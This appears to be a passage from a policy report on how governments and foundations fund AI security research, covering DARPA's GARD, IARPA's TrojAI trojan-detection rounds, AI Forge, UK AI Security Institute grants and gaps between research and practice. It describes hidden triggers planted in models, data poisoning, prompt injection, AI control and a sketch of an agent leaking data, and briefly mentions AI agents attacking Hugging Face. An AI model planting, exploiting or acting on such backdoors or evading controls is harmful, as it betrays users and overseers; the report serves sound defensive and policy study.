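The new defence in the example would pass the second phase for images. To pass the third, it would have to keep accuracy above 86%.

The target of 100 for sound and video looks like a mistake. A perfect defence recovers all the lost accuracy, so it can be 100 times better than the existing defence only if the existing one recovers less than 1% of it. If the existing defence in the example had recovered just one of the 80 points lost, a perfect new one would have scored only 80. DARPA may have expected the existing defences to be useless, since it noted that nobody had yet published a defence against physical attacks on audio systems. It also said it would interpret the targets in light of other measures, such as computing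 cost.

A more serious weakness is that GARD relied entirely on published attacks. It did not let its research teams invent new ones, although the testbed's builders could adapt published attacks to new settings. This restriction can make a weak defence look strong. The made-up defence that rounds the brightness of a photograph, for example, would have had a perfect recovery score of 1 under the standard attack but 0 under an attack adapted to the rounding. By 2019 an evaluator could have exposed that weakness with published methods. But Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that each defence needs an attack tailored to it, and a new kind of defence may have no suitable attack in the literature.

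The programme's web page, DARPA's *GARD*, doesn't give any scores against the targets, so readers can't tell from it how close the teams came. Instead, it lists what other researchers can now use:

- Armory, a testbed that runs defences against known attacks in a repeatable way
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences
- APRICOT, a set of images for studying printed patches that fool object detectors
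- a collection of "test dummies", each representing a common approach to defence

The toolbox existed before GARD, and the programme was paying to develop it further (DARPA, 2021). GARD's manager told MeriTalk that fields such as cryptography had improved because everyone could try to break things. That is a good reason to publish the testbed, which outsiders could use without accepting DARPA's targets.

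In March 2024 DARPA said that it had transferred defensive technology from its GARD programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024). This shows that GARD had a customer, but not whether the technology protected a system in use.

### TrojAI and hidden triggers

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, chose a narrower problem: the hidden triggers, or "trojans", that an attacker can plant in a model during training. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but might classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The agencies often get models from other people and can't inspect the training data, so IARPA asked whether someone could detect a trojan by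 examining only the finished model.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the history and results of IARPA's programme. IARPA held a meeting for potential applicants in February 2019, invited applications in May and started the programme in 2020. In 2022 it extended the work to more kinds of AI and to removing triggers as well as detecting them. Four research teams, named after Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, developed the methods. NIST ran the tests with help from other laboratories.

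For each round, NIST trained many models, some with hidden triggers. It published some of the models for the teams to practise on and kept the rest secret. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it on a machine with no network connection. The detector had to give the probability that each secret model contained a trigger, and NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Because teams could submit about every twelve hours and might gradually tune their detectors to the secret models, NIST held back another set to check for this.

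Most of the detectors used one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast but works best on small models. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave as a trigger would. It takes much more computation, and was arguably the most successful approach in the programme.

IARPA at first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises a detector by −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the correct answer. A detector that is 90% sure of a wrong answer gets a penalty of 2.3, and one that is 99.9% sure gets 6.9. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and they spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities without getting any better at finding triggers.

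NIST therefore switched its main score to AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen model with a trigger as more likely to have one than a randomly chosen clean model. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In August 2020 one detector had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by answering "50%" every time.

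The table shows the best AUC that the teams reached with trigger inversion in some of the rounds:

| Round | What the models did | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judged whether a text was positive or negative | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Answered questions | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Located objects in images | 0.96 |
| July 2023 | Acted in a simple simulated world | 1.00 |
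| November 2023 | Identified malicious Android apps | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Identified malicious network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generated text | 1.00 |

These figures are more trustworthy than those defenders usually publish, because the teams never saw the test models. But they come only from the rounds in which Reese and colleagues considered the method successful, a little over half of the total. A high score in one round also didn't mean a detector would work in the next. Adapting a detector from images to text took teams a lot of work, and many detectors were very sensitive to details such as how long NIST had trained a model.

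The perfect score for language models in April 2024 needs careful interpretation because of how NIST made the test models. NIST inserted fixed phrases as triggers for fixed responses, and kept only models in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. It also made all the models by modifying existing ones, which Reese and colleagues say makes detection much easier than training from scratch does.

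Evaluators later tried the four best detectors, which had all scored 1.00 in the official test, on 12 models that NIST had rejected because their triggers worked less often. The detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for the exact scores to mean much, but the drop is a concern because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work 95% of the time. In an earlier round with question-answering models, though, most detectors' scores fell by less than 0.05 on weaker triggers.

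Clean models also caused problems for detectors. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger. An attacker could still exploit the shortcut, even though nobody planted it. This partly undermines IARPA's original question, since a buyer needs to know about both planted and accidental weaknesses.

Removing triggers proved harder than finding them. An SRI method that corrects the internal signals of image classifiers scored 0.94 on a measure of how well a method reduces successful attacks while preserving ordinary performance, where 1 appears to be the ideal. But no method can guarantee that a trigger is gone.

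Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations combine several safeguards, including checking where a model came from and monitoring it while it runs. Officials, research teams and evaluators wrote the report together, so it isn't an independent assessment of whether IARPA set the right tests. They do admit, however, that the programme attracted fewer outside researchers than IARPA had hoped.

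The test models, the software that ran the rounds, and models that NIST made but never used are all still public. The government's data catalogue lists the unused models as *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. Evaluators found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which is a good argument for funding more than one team, even if a single team has the best individual score.

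### AI Forge and SABER

DARPA's newer programme SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) focuses on attacks on military systems, which GARD's rules excluded. It aims to build a red team with the tools and skills to test AI in battlefield equipment. The team's tests could show whether attacks from the research literature work on real equipment, which GARD's general scenarios could not show.

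AI Forge is a joint effort by DARPA, NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. Its June 2026 report, DARPA's *AI Forge*, sets out 15 challenges for university researchers, five in each of three areas. Interpretability means making a model's behaviour understandable to people, and control means keeping AI systems to what their operators intend. The third area, robustness against attack, contains these challenges:

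- training models safely on data that may be poisoned
- defending against attackers, including AI systems, that probe repeatedly and adapt
- keeping a group of agents working when an attacker has taken over some of them
- protecting systems that keep learning while in use
- measuring robustness well enough to support decisions about certification

The White House chose the three areas before anyone picked the challenges, when its 2025 AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led programme on them. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. According to the report, the participants reached consensus on the challenges. The organisers also talked to the people who wrote the plan.

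People at the workshop looked for problems that matter to national security but promise companies no immediate profit. Companies are well placed to identify the research they won't pay for, but the report doesn't mention any university researchers at the workshop, who will have to do the work.

Choosing the areas first affected the result. Protecting model weights with special hardware isn't among the challenges, although experts in both scored agendas rated such work as important. It may have fallen outside the three areas. Another challenge, securing systems that learn continuously, depends on the report's disputed position that the benefits of these systems outweigh the risks. Attackers have tried to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, so some might prefer to retrain a model at intervals on data that people have checked.

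The report answers fewer of Heilmeier's questions than GARD's invitation does. It explains what researchers should try to do and who would benefit, but not how much the projects will cost or how long they will take, and it sets no numerical targets. One of its measures of success is a lasting partnership between government, companies and universities, a test that would be hard to fail.

The report invites ideas and proposals for what it calls a series of fast-paced projects, and says AI Forge will give researchers access to powerful models and computers. It indicates that AI Forge intends to fund the agenda, but it announces no awards and states no budget, either overall or for any of the 15 challenges.

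### Requests for information

Outsiders can influence an agency's plans before it invites proposals. The agency publishes questions and a deadline, and anyone may reply, though the agency doesn't have to follow the advice. An agency can also pay for advice, as NSF did when it asked the National Academies to hold their April 2026 meeting.

In 2026 CAISI asked how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. The Computing Community Consortium replied jointly with the Computing Research Association, which had held the 2003 conference on trustworthy computing. According to Mackoul's summary, they identified several unsolved problems, including how a person can safely lend an agent their passwords and other credentials, who is responsible when an agent's security fails, and how to stop one compromised agent from misleading others.

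They also suggested that researchers could start by rethinking fuzz testing for agents that don't respond the same way every time. In fuzz testing, a tester feeds a program large numbers of strange inputs to see what breaks. Other starting points were to study how well agents can police other agents, and how to tell whether an agent is dealing with a person or another machine. They urged NIST to explain what it expects when a company says that a human is "in the loop", and to encourage companies to build in security from the start.

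A year earlier, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked what should go into a national plan for AI research. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI* proposed four goals:

- better security, reliability and tests of what models can do
- secure supply chains and infrastructure
- ways to monitor the AI capabilities of adversaries
- work on systems with many agents

IAPS cited its survey of 105 research areas as part of its expertise, but its goals don't simply follow the survey's ranking. Recommending infrastructure security was reasonable despite its low tractability ratings, because a national government can spend far more than the $10 million in the survey's question.

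It is hard to know whether either response changed anything. AI Forge includes the security of groups of agents, which both responses raised. But companies and officials could easily have thought of that themselves, and the AI Forge report doesn't list public comments among its sources. Replying to a request takes time, so agencies probably hear most from organisations with staff who can write responses. An agency could make its decisions easier to follow by publishing a short table of the suggestions it received, what it did with each, and why.

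### Fixed tests and changing attacks

Fixed tests have clear advantages. GARD's formulas compared every new defence with an existing one, so a team couldn't claim success just by beating an undefended model. In TrojAI, teams using different methods faced the same secret models, and the scores showed which methods worked. The results also exposed a fault in IARPA's scoring. Without a common test, each team would probably have chosen one that suited its detector, as many researchers had done earlier when testing their defences.

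But a fixed test can also keep researchers working on an attack that has become less important. GARD's invitation focused on images, sound and video, and made text optional. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about a year before the programme's planned end, and prompt injection soon became a major concern. GARD could add attacks published while it was running, but teams had organised their work around cameras and microphones.

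TrojAI adapted better because its rounds were short. Its evaluators moved from images to text in 2021, and began work on large language models after Meta released the weights of one in 2023. They still tested mostly simple triggers. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that they had not originally imagined some later threats, such as triggers that make a language model ignore its safety training or write insecure code. They now call large language models an unsolved security challenge and say that traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. The four best detectors all scored 1.00 on language models in 2024, but that round tested a much easier problem than the one organisations now face.

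An agency can reduce this danger by fixing the test for each round rather than for the whole programme. It could keep some old test models in every round to measure progress across rounds, and pay a separate team to look for attacks that the test misses. GARD would have benefited from such a team, since it didn't let its researchers invent attacks. TrojAI's evaluators did something similar when they tried the rejected models, but only after the official round had shown perfect scores.

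AI Forge's organisers plan to update their list of challenges every six months. This should help them keep up with new attacks, but it could also leave researchers without a stable goal. A university team may need six months just to hire people, and by then the organisers might have rewritten its challenge. The organisers could avoid this by agreeing on a test with each team at the start and keeping it until that project ends, while still updating the list for new applicants.

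## How institutes and foundations turn an agenda into grants

Institutes and foundations usually leave more to applicants than DARPA does, which sets its research teams' goals and the tests they must pass. They publish an agenda, issue a call for proposals based on it, ask reviewers to judge the applications, and pay for a mix of projects researchers designed themselves. This gives someone with an unexpected idea a better chance of getting money. The funder still has a lot of influence over which problems people study, because it words the topics, limits the size of grants, decides who may apply, picks the reviewers, and sometimes provides the models or computers a project needs.

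### The UK AI Security Institute's agenda

In May 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute set out eleven areas of research in *Our Research Agenda*. Six are kinds of risk, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and the manipulation of people. Two concern measurement, and aim to make tests of AI systems more rigorous and to get models to show their full abilities in those tests. The other three are solutions: safeguards against misuse and attack; control, which means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it tries to cause harm; and alignment, which means building systems that don't try to cause harm.

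The institute looked for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially where the most advanced AI makes them worse. It also favoured solutions that a government-backed organisation is well placed to deliver. It did not rank the areas or estimate their cost, and it kept some of its objectives secret because the work is sensitive.

Protecting AI systems from attackers takes up a small part of the agenda. Under safeguards, the institute wants to detect or limit poisoning, improve defences against prompt injection, and build stronger attacks to test those defences. Most of the other work is about harm that AI systems, or people using them, might do.

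For control and alignment, the institute finds problems by sketching safety cases and looking for missing evidence, as it did for debate. One sketch is about whether an agent inside an AI company could leak sensitive data. The argument depends partly on a red team finding out how well the model can steal data. Previous tests gave the attacking model hand-tuned software and instructions. The institute therefore wants to build more realistic attackers, for instance by retraining the model to attack.

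### Three grant schemes

Three of the institute's grant schemes overlap with this agenda, but only the Alignment Project opened after the agenda came out.

| Scheme | Opened | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | October 2024 | £8.5 million announced; up to £200,000 a project | 20 awards from more than 300 applications |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million announced; £50,000 to £200,000 a project | Enough money for 25 to 100 awards |
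| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million, later £27 million; £50,000 to £1 million a project | 60 awards from more than 800 applications |

The Systemic Safety Grants were meant to protect the institutions that adopt AI, such as hospitals and banks. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice. The 20 grants were worth at most £200,000 each, so they total no more than £4 million, less than half the sum Werner (2024) reported in *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*. The institute presumably kept the rest for later.

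Judging by their titles, most of the 20 projects study how courts, workplaces, public services and other institutions cope with AI. They fit the agenda's area of societal resilience, which the institute described as a new activity for 2025. Only two are clearly close to AI security in the narrow sense. A team at Oxford proposed to evaluate and certify agents that operate a computer, and a team at Imperial College a framework for running models confidentially. No title mentions prompt injection or poisoned data.

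The Challenge Fund matches the agenda much better. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists the fund's four topics as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, all of which became areas of the agenda two months later. The fund therefore offered its £5 million budget, reported in SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, before outsiders could read the full agenda. The institute probably settled these priorities internally first, then used them for both the call and the agenda.

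Not all eleven areas are likely to receive grants. The agenda describes grants mainly as a way to get outsiders working on solutions, while the institute's own staff build many of the tests for dangerous abilities. Those tests often need early access to unreleased models, or advice from intelligence and police experts, which few universities have. The institute can also pay outsiders to do work it lacks time for. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, Challenge Fund applicants had to propose research that would not happen without the money. The condition is sensible, but reviewers can hardly check it, because they would have to know what each applicant would do if rejected.

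### How the Alignment Project chose its 60 projects

The AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with other governments, foundations and companies. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund grew from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

The call covers control and alignment, and groups narrower topics by discipline so that an economist or mathematician can find one without knowing AI safety. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says the institute deliberately concentrated on areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate. That is a fairly bold choice, since experts who rank problems tend to favor those that are already popular.

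The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists many subproblems for some topics and few for others. The institute warns that the difference reflects where it and its collaborators have worked so far, not which topics it considers more important. Applicants may still favour the detailed topics, because it is much easier to write a convincing proposal about a question that someone has already broken down.

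The project is about alignment, but a few of its questions belong to AI security. The AI Security Institute's *Research Areas in Information Theory and Cryptography* includes the question of when it is possible to defend a model against a hidden trigger. One known method for planting undetectable triggers needs a network with an unusual mathematical structure, and the institute wants to know whether a more general method exists. The answer would help show whether such triggers are a practical danger.

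Applicants to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project first submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget (*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*). The institute judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to lead to something usable, and whether the team could carry it out. It shortlisted 101 applications, roughly one in eight, and funded 59% of those, so most of the selection depended on the 1,200-word expression of interest and the applicants' records.

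The institute's original timetable, set before it knew that more than 800 applications would arrive, allowed only a week for this first stage. The institute had planned to announce decisions by 19 November 2025, but the public announcements came the following February. That month, Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced that two of its researchers had won funding from a Canadian partner in the coalition.

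The innovation criterion calls for more than incremental improvements. This suits a field that needs new ideas, but it could count against proposals to carefully retest published defences, even though such retesting exposed most of the failures in adversarial machine learning.

Each shortlisted applicant worked with a research sponsor for about four weeks to improve the proposal. The sponsors did not sit on the final panel, which limits favouritism, though they may have steered proposals towards the institute's way of thinking. Newcomers probably gained most from the help. Each funder in the coalition could score applications by its own criteria.

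The institute pays monthly in arrears, after receiving progress reports, so a small group without savings may struggle to hire anyone. Companies could apply, subject to extra conditions, whereas the Challenge Fund was open only to universities and non-profit organisations. Winners could get computing time from Amazon's cloud business, a member of the coalition.

The institute describes three of the 60 projects. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules, incentives, and what an AI system remembers or forgets could influence its behaviour. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. All three projects fit the agenda's sections on control and alignment.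 The Stanford project fits especially well because the institute wants proofs about what a model will be like once training has settled. None of the three is mainly about outside attackers, but the institute chose them to show the portfolio's range, so they don't indicate how common work on outside attackers is among the 60.

The AI Security Institute promised another round for the summer of 2026 when it announced the awards. It later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. More than 700 applications had been unsuccessful, and this left the applicants without the next round, in which they might have tried again.

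### What Schmidt Sciences leaves out

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic funder that helped organise the workshop on agents, also belongs to the Alignment Project's coalition. It drew up its own 2026 agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, with advice from experts in universities, companies and non-profits. The agenda has three aims: to understand and forecast when models pursue the wrong goals, to find measurements and remedies that still work in new conditions, and to oversee systems that are better than people at a task or that interact with one another.

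The accompanying Schmidt Sciences call offered either up to $1 million or between $1 million and $5 million for projects lasting one to three years. Applications closed in May 2026, and the funder planned to announce its decisions that summer. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, a notice for job and grant seekers, also lists computing power, help from software engineers and credits for using leading companies' models as support applicants could get. Credits let researchers send a model questions and read its answers, which isn't enough for projects that need to change the model's weights.

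Schmidt Sciences was unusually specific about what it would not fund. It excluded work on discovering jailbreaks unless the work contributed to a basic science of robustness. It also excluded safeguards such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, which would rule out several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025. There is a reasonable case for excluding filters, although researchers with promising new ones must then find money elsewhere. Companies that sell AI products have their own reasons to pay for filters, and less reason to pay for a theory that would help their competitors equally.

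A funder may exclude a topic from one programme because it funds that topic through another. Schmidt Sciences rejected projects solely about interpretability because it was running a separate pilot programme for them, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*.

### Open Philanthropy's call and trust between agents

Open Philanthropy, a large US foundation now called Coefficient Giving, issued a call in 2025 for technical research on AI safety in 21 areas. It expected to spend about $40 million, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026). Transformer, a news site that gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy, counted about $12 million in grants from the foundation for technical work on alignment and oversight in 2024 (*UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). Transformer's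 categories may differ from those in the call.

Divided equally, $40 million would give each area slightly less than $2 million. The experts in the IAPS survey rated each area's tractability assuming five times as much. But the foundation didn't have to divide the money equally, and a broad call lets a funder support good proposals in any area. The $40 million was only a plan, so it doesn't show which areas attracted good proposals.

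The Paris Peace Forum reports that AI safety research grew after 2016 largely because a single foundation kept supporting it, and that this foundation's views influenced fellowships, university grants and new organisations at the same time. Researchers who disagreed with those views had few other places to apply.

Several funders have pooled money to study how AI agents can interact safely. They include Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government agency for ambitious research. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* describes their call for proposals as covering unexpected collective behaviour, coordination problems, and tools to monitor and govern large groups of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists two grant sizes,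 up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million, for one or two years.

The separate Schmidt Sciences agenda is clearer about what trust between agents requires. Agents would need identities that others can check, reputations, and ways to make binding commitments or prove a fact without revealing everything behind it. An investigator should also be able to trace any action to a responsible person or organisation. The pharmacy's agent in the earlier example could use such a system to distinguish the clinic's order from a sentence a patient had written.

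Applications for the joint call closed on 8 August 2026, four weeks after OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, so applicants could learn something from it. The funders didn't expect to announce their decisions until autumn.

Some of these calls share funders, so they reflect fewer independent opinions than there are calls. Schmidt Sciences belongs to the Alignment Project, runs its own calls, manages the joint call on agents and has given money to an industry fund for AI safety. ARIA supports both the Alignment Project and the joint call. A shared fund can pay for larger portfolios, but if its members misjudge a topic, they may repeat the mistake in every call they support.

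### The gap between AI safety and cybersecurity

The Paris Peace Forum wrote its white paper with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation. The paper is part of INTAiC, a wider project on attackers who use AI to break into ordinary computer systems, so its scope only partly overlaps with protecting AI systems themselves. The project began with a discussion in Paris in February 2026, then consulted researchers and funders in ten countries. The paper quotes them anonymously and combines their views with a map of published funding.

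The map shows that foundations focused on AI safety seldom support cybersecurity, and that those supporting cybersecurity mostly fund the protection of infrastructure and communities. The Hewlett Foundation gave $160 million to cybersecurity work before its programme ended in 2023. It returned to the field in July 2026 with a pledge of $100 million over five years, and made protecting infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks a priority. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and foundations finance, was one of the few earlier funds to cover both fields. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports grants totalling more than $5 million to 11 organisations, after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, agents and synthetic content.

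Government money is uneven too. Germany and Japan are building the ability to test AI models, but their institutes don't pay outside researchers. Research that depends on a few donors can stop suddenly. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed a fund that committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months, but the researchers lost that support when FTX collapsed in 2022.

The paper claims that philanthropists spend about $1 on AI safety and security research for every $400 invested each year in making AI more capable. Its own figures don't support that ratio. It estimates philanthropic spending at around $200 million a year and investment in capabilities at hundreds of billions. A ratio of 400 to 1 would mean $80 billion in capabilities investment, and at $200 billion the ratio would be 1,000 to 1. The comparison also leaves out what governments and companies spend on safety.

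The Paris Peace Forum nevertheless thinks that how funders distribute money is a bigger problem than how much they give. Researchers complained that reviewers often understood only half of a proposal that combined AI with cybersecurity. Some funding calls were for AI development and others for security operations, so applicants changed their projects to fit. Rejected applicants have reason to blame reviewers, but the paper also cites a 2016 study in *Nature* which found that interdisciplinary proposals succeed less often.

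The paper also cites studies of research funding in general, which suggest that calls on a set theme change the direction of research only gradually, and about as much as funding with no set theme. New money tends to strengthen existing networks of collaborators. If this holds for AI security, funders may need to pay for training and new research groups in addition to publishing better questions.

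### Slow and unreliable reviews

One US philanthropist told the INTAiC organisers that five months from funding call to payment was probably the best case. The paper cites tests in which the length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone doubled every 4.7 months, slightly less than that best case.

Competing for grants is also expensive. If each of the 800 expressions of interest in the Alignment Project took five working days, each full proposal took another 20, and a day's work cost £400, applicants spent about £2.4 million competing for £27 million. Requiring a full proposal from everyone would have raised that to £8 million. The two-stage process therefore saves a lot of work, but it makes a hurried first stage more dangerous.

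More careful reviews might not help much. According to a study cited in the paper, two reviewers who assess the same proposal in detail agree hardly more often than chance would predict. The paper describes several remedies from other fields. A funder can reserve part of its budget for risky projects or treat strong disagreement between reviewers as a sign of promise. It can also draw lots, as the Volkswagen Foundation has done with proposals that pass a quality threshold. The Alignment Project, for instance, shortlisted 101 proposals. If its reviewers had agreed on the best 40 and the worst 30, they could have awarded the other 20 grants by lot among the remaining 31. That would have been quicker than arguing about differences they couldn't reliably detect.

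Funders and researchers are to agree on INTAiC's planned roadmap and revise it as AI changes. Funders would also work on faster decisions and joint reviews, while keeping their separate mandates. Involving funders from the beginning should make the listed problems more likely to be funded. It could also make it worse for a researcher to have a topic left off the list, since every funder might be using it.

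### Engineering that small grants can't buy

The largest grant in these calls is about $5 million, most are below $1 million, and few run for more than three years. That is enough to pay several researchers to study prompt injection or write a proof, but not to design, manufacture and test hardware that keeps a model's weights secret from a hostile state. The hardware work could take up to four years and cost more than $10 million, according to the estimates in the two scored agendas.

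Grants can pay for parts of such work. Imperial College's project on confidential AI received at most £200,000, which might produce a prototype that runs on existing hardware. Someone then has to turn the prototype into a product, pay independent testers to attack it and maintain it for years. Researchers told the INTAiC organisers that some of their work was too applied for research funders but not mature enough for those who pay for finished systems. Schmidt Sciences, for example, excludes near-term product engineering from its call.

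There is little public evidence about who pays for the expensive stages. Canada's research council and its signals-intelligence agency jointly fund projects on robust and secure AI that last several years and cost several million dollars each, a modest sum for new hardware. Italy has set aside up to €1 billion in venture capital for companies working on AI and cybersecurity. Investors expect a return, so this money suits a security product with many customers better than one that only a few AI developers need. Those developers could pay for it themselves, and probably pay for some of it, but they mostly keep private what they spend on protecting their own models.

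A foundation could make a large project less risky. With $1 million, it could hire specialists to attack the confidential-computing hardware already on sale and publish their findings. A government would then know which weaknesses a much more expensive design had to fix.

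## Incentives and interests that shape which problems are studied

A published agenda is only one influence on what researchers study. A doctoral student needs results within a few years and a model that she is able and allowed to attack. Companies and governments decide how much she can learn about real attacks. The experts who write agendas have interests too, and some sell the kind of work they recommend.

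### Problems that are easy to publish

By some counts, adversarial machine learning makes up less than 1% of academic AI research, and much of that work deals with a few types of attack, such as doctored images. This figure comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a July 2022 workshop held by centres at Georgetown and Stanford universities. According to the report, academics, companies and government researchers all have reasons to pursue small improvements in a summary score.

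Research on doctored images is relatively easy to start and publish. Anyone can download a standard set of images and a trained classifier, and a new attack that cuts the classifier's accuracy under attack from 50% to 45% is publishable. A researcher who wanted to learn how criminals get past a bank's fraud detector would first have to persuade the bank to share its data, and the bank might then refuse to let her publish.

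Researchers' training also shapes which problems they study. The practitioners interviewed for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) often described whole pipelines with several uses of machine learning, while researchers tend to study one isolated model. Someone with a background in machine learning can attack a single model with tools she already knows, but attacking a pipeline also takes knowledge of networks, databases and access control. Gekker and colleagues warn that a threat model may be too abstract to use, or too narrow to anticipate new threats, if the project lacks either machine-learning researchers or security practitioners.

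Legal risk gives researchers another reason to run their tests in the laboratory. According to Musser and colleagues, people still dispute how far the main US anti-hacking law applies to researchers who probe other people's systems in good faith. A company can remove most of that risk by inviting researchers to test its product. Without an invitation, a cautious researcher will attack a copy on her own computer.

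### The distance between research and practice

Three studies from 2020 to 2023 examined how well research matched practice. They covered different things: what organisations fear, what attackers do, and what an outsider can reach.

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations about the security of their machine-learning systems. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. They also chose the attack that would affect them most:

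| Attack | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing private training data from the model | 4 |
| Planting a hidden trigger | 4 |
| Finding out whether a person's data was used in training | 3 |
| Altering an input to fool the model | 2 |
| Altering a physical object to fool the model | 0 |

Altered inputs, the most popular subject in the research literature, ranked near the bottom of the organisations' choices. The numbers need some caution because they add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack. The paper also gives the share without the right security tools as both 25 of 28 and 22 of 25. Most of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields, and none was a startup. Few if any made cars or drones, which may explain why none chose attacks that use physical objects.

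Organisations' fears are also poor evidence of what attackers do. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked first among those fears partly because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages. One security analyst said the biggest threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked futuristic.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that real attackers use simple tactics, such as cropping and blurring images on phishing pages. Some of the researchers worked at Meta and Norton, which see attacks that academics rarely can. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), the team found no concrete evidence that anyone had ever used gradients to get past an intrusion detector. But a defender who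 finds a misclassified file usually can't tell how the attacker worked out what to change, so gradient attacks could happen without leaving much evidence.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems at work, and compared the access outsiders had to the model and its data with the access published attacks require. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders the access needed to fool a model using its internal weights. An attacker who needs only to send inputs and see the outputs could try to fool 34.6% of the systems.

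The number of inputs matters too:

| Queries an outsider may send | Share of respondents | Papers whose attack needs that many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

(The remaining 19.1% did not answer.) An attack that needs 1,000 queries is possible on about 24% of the systems. Cutting that to 100 queries is technically impressive but raises the share only to 29%, while cutting it to a handful could raise it to 44%. Further research would therefore help attackers most below 100 queries, but researchers had mostly stopped in the range where improvements made the least difference.

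Poisoning research also often assumed conditions that were uncommon in practice. Of 16 papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, but most companies got either much less or much more of their data from public sources. Nearly half of the respondents adapted a model that someone else had trained, but only 12 of 32 papers on hidden triggers had studied that situation.

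Grosse and colleagues still concluded that all six types of attack they examined were possible against some real systems. Their survey counted only the access that companies give openly, so it left out attackers who break in and most employees who act dishonestly. It also excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about prompt injection.

The three studies are less independent than they look. The paper by Apruzzese and colleagues grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in July 2022, which, according to their slides, opened with a talk by Grosse about an earlier survey of practitioners. Anderson, a co-author of that paper, had already compared research with practice in a 2021 talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*. He contrasted more than 2,300 papers in six years with a survey in which almost 90% of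 organisations said they could not protect their models. That survey was probably the one by Siva Kumar, then his colleague at Microsoft, who also helped organise the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe. The three studies' methods differ enough that their agreement is still some evidence, but a few people have shaped much of this debate.

### What companies and governments keep secret

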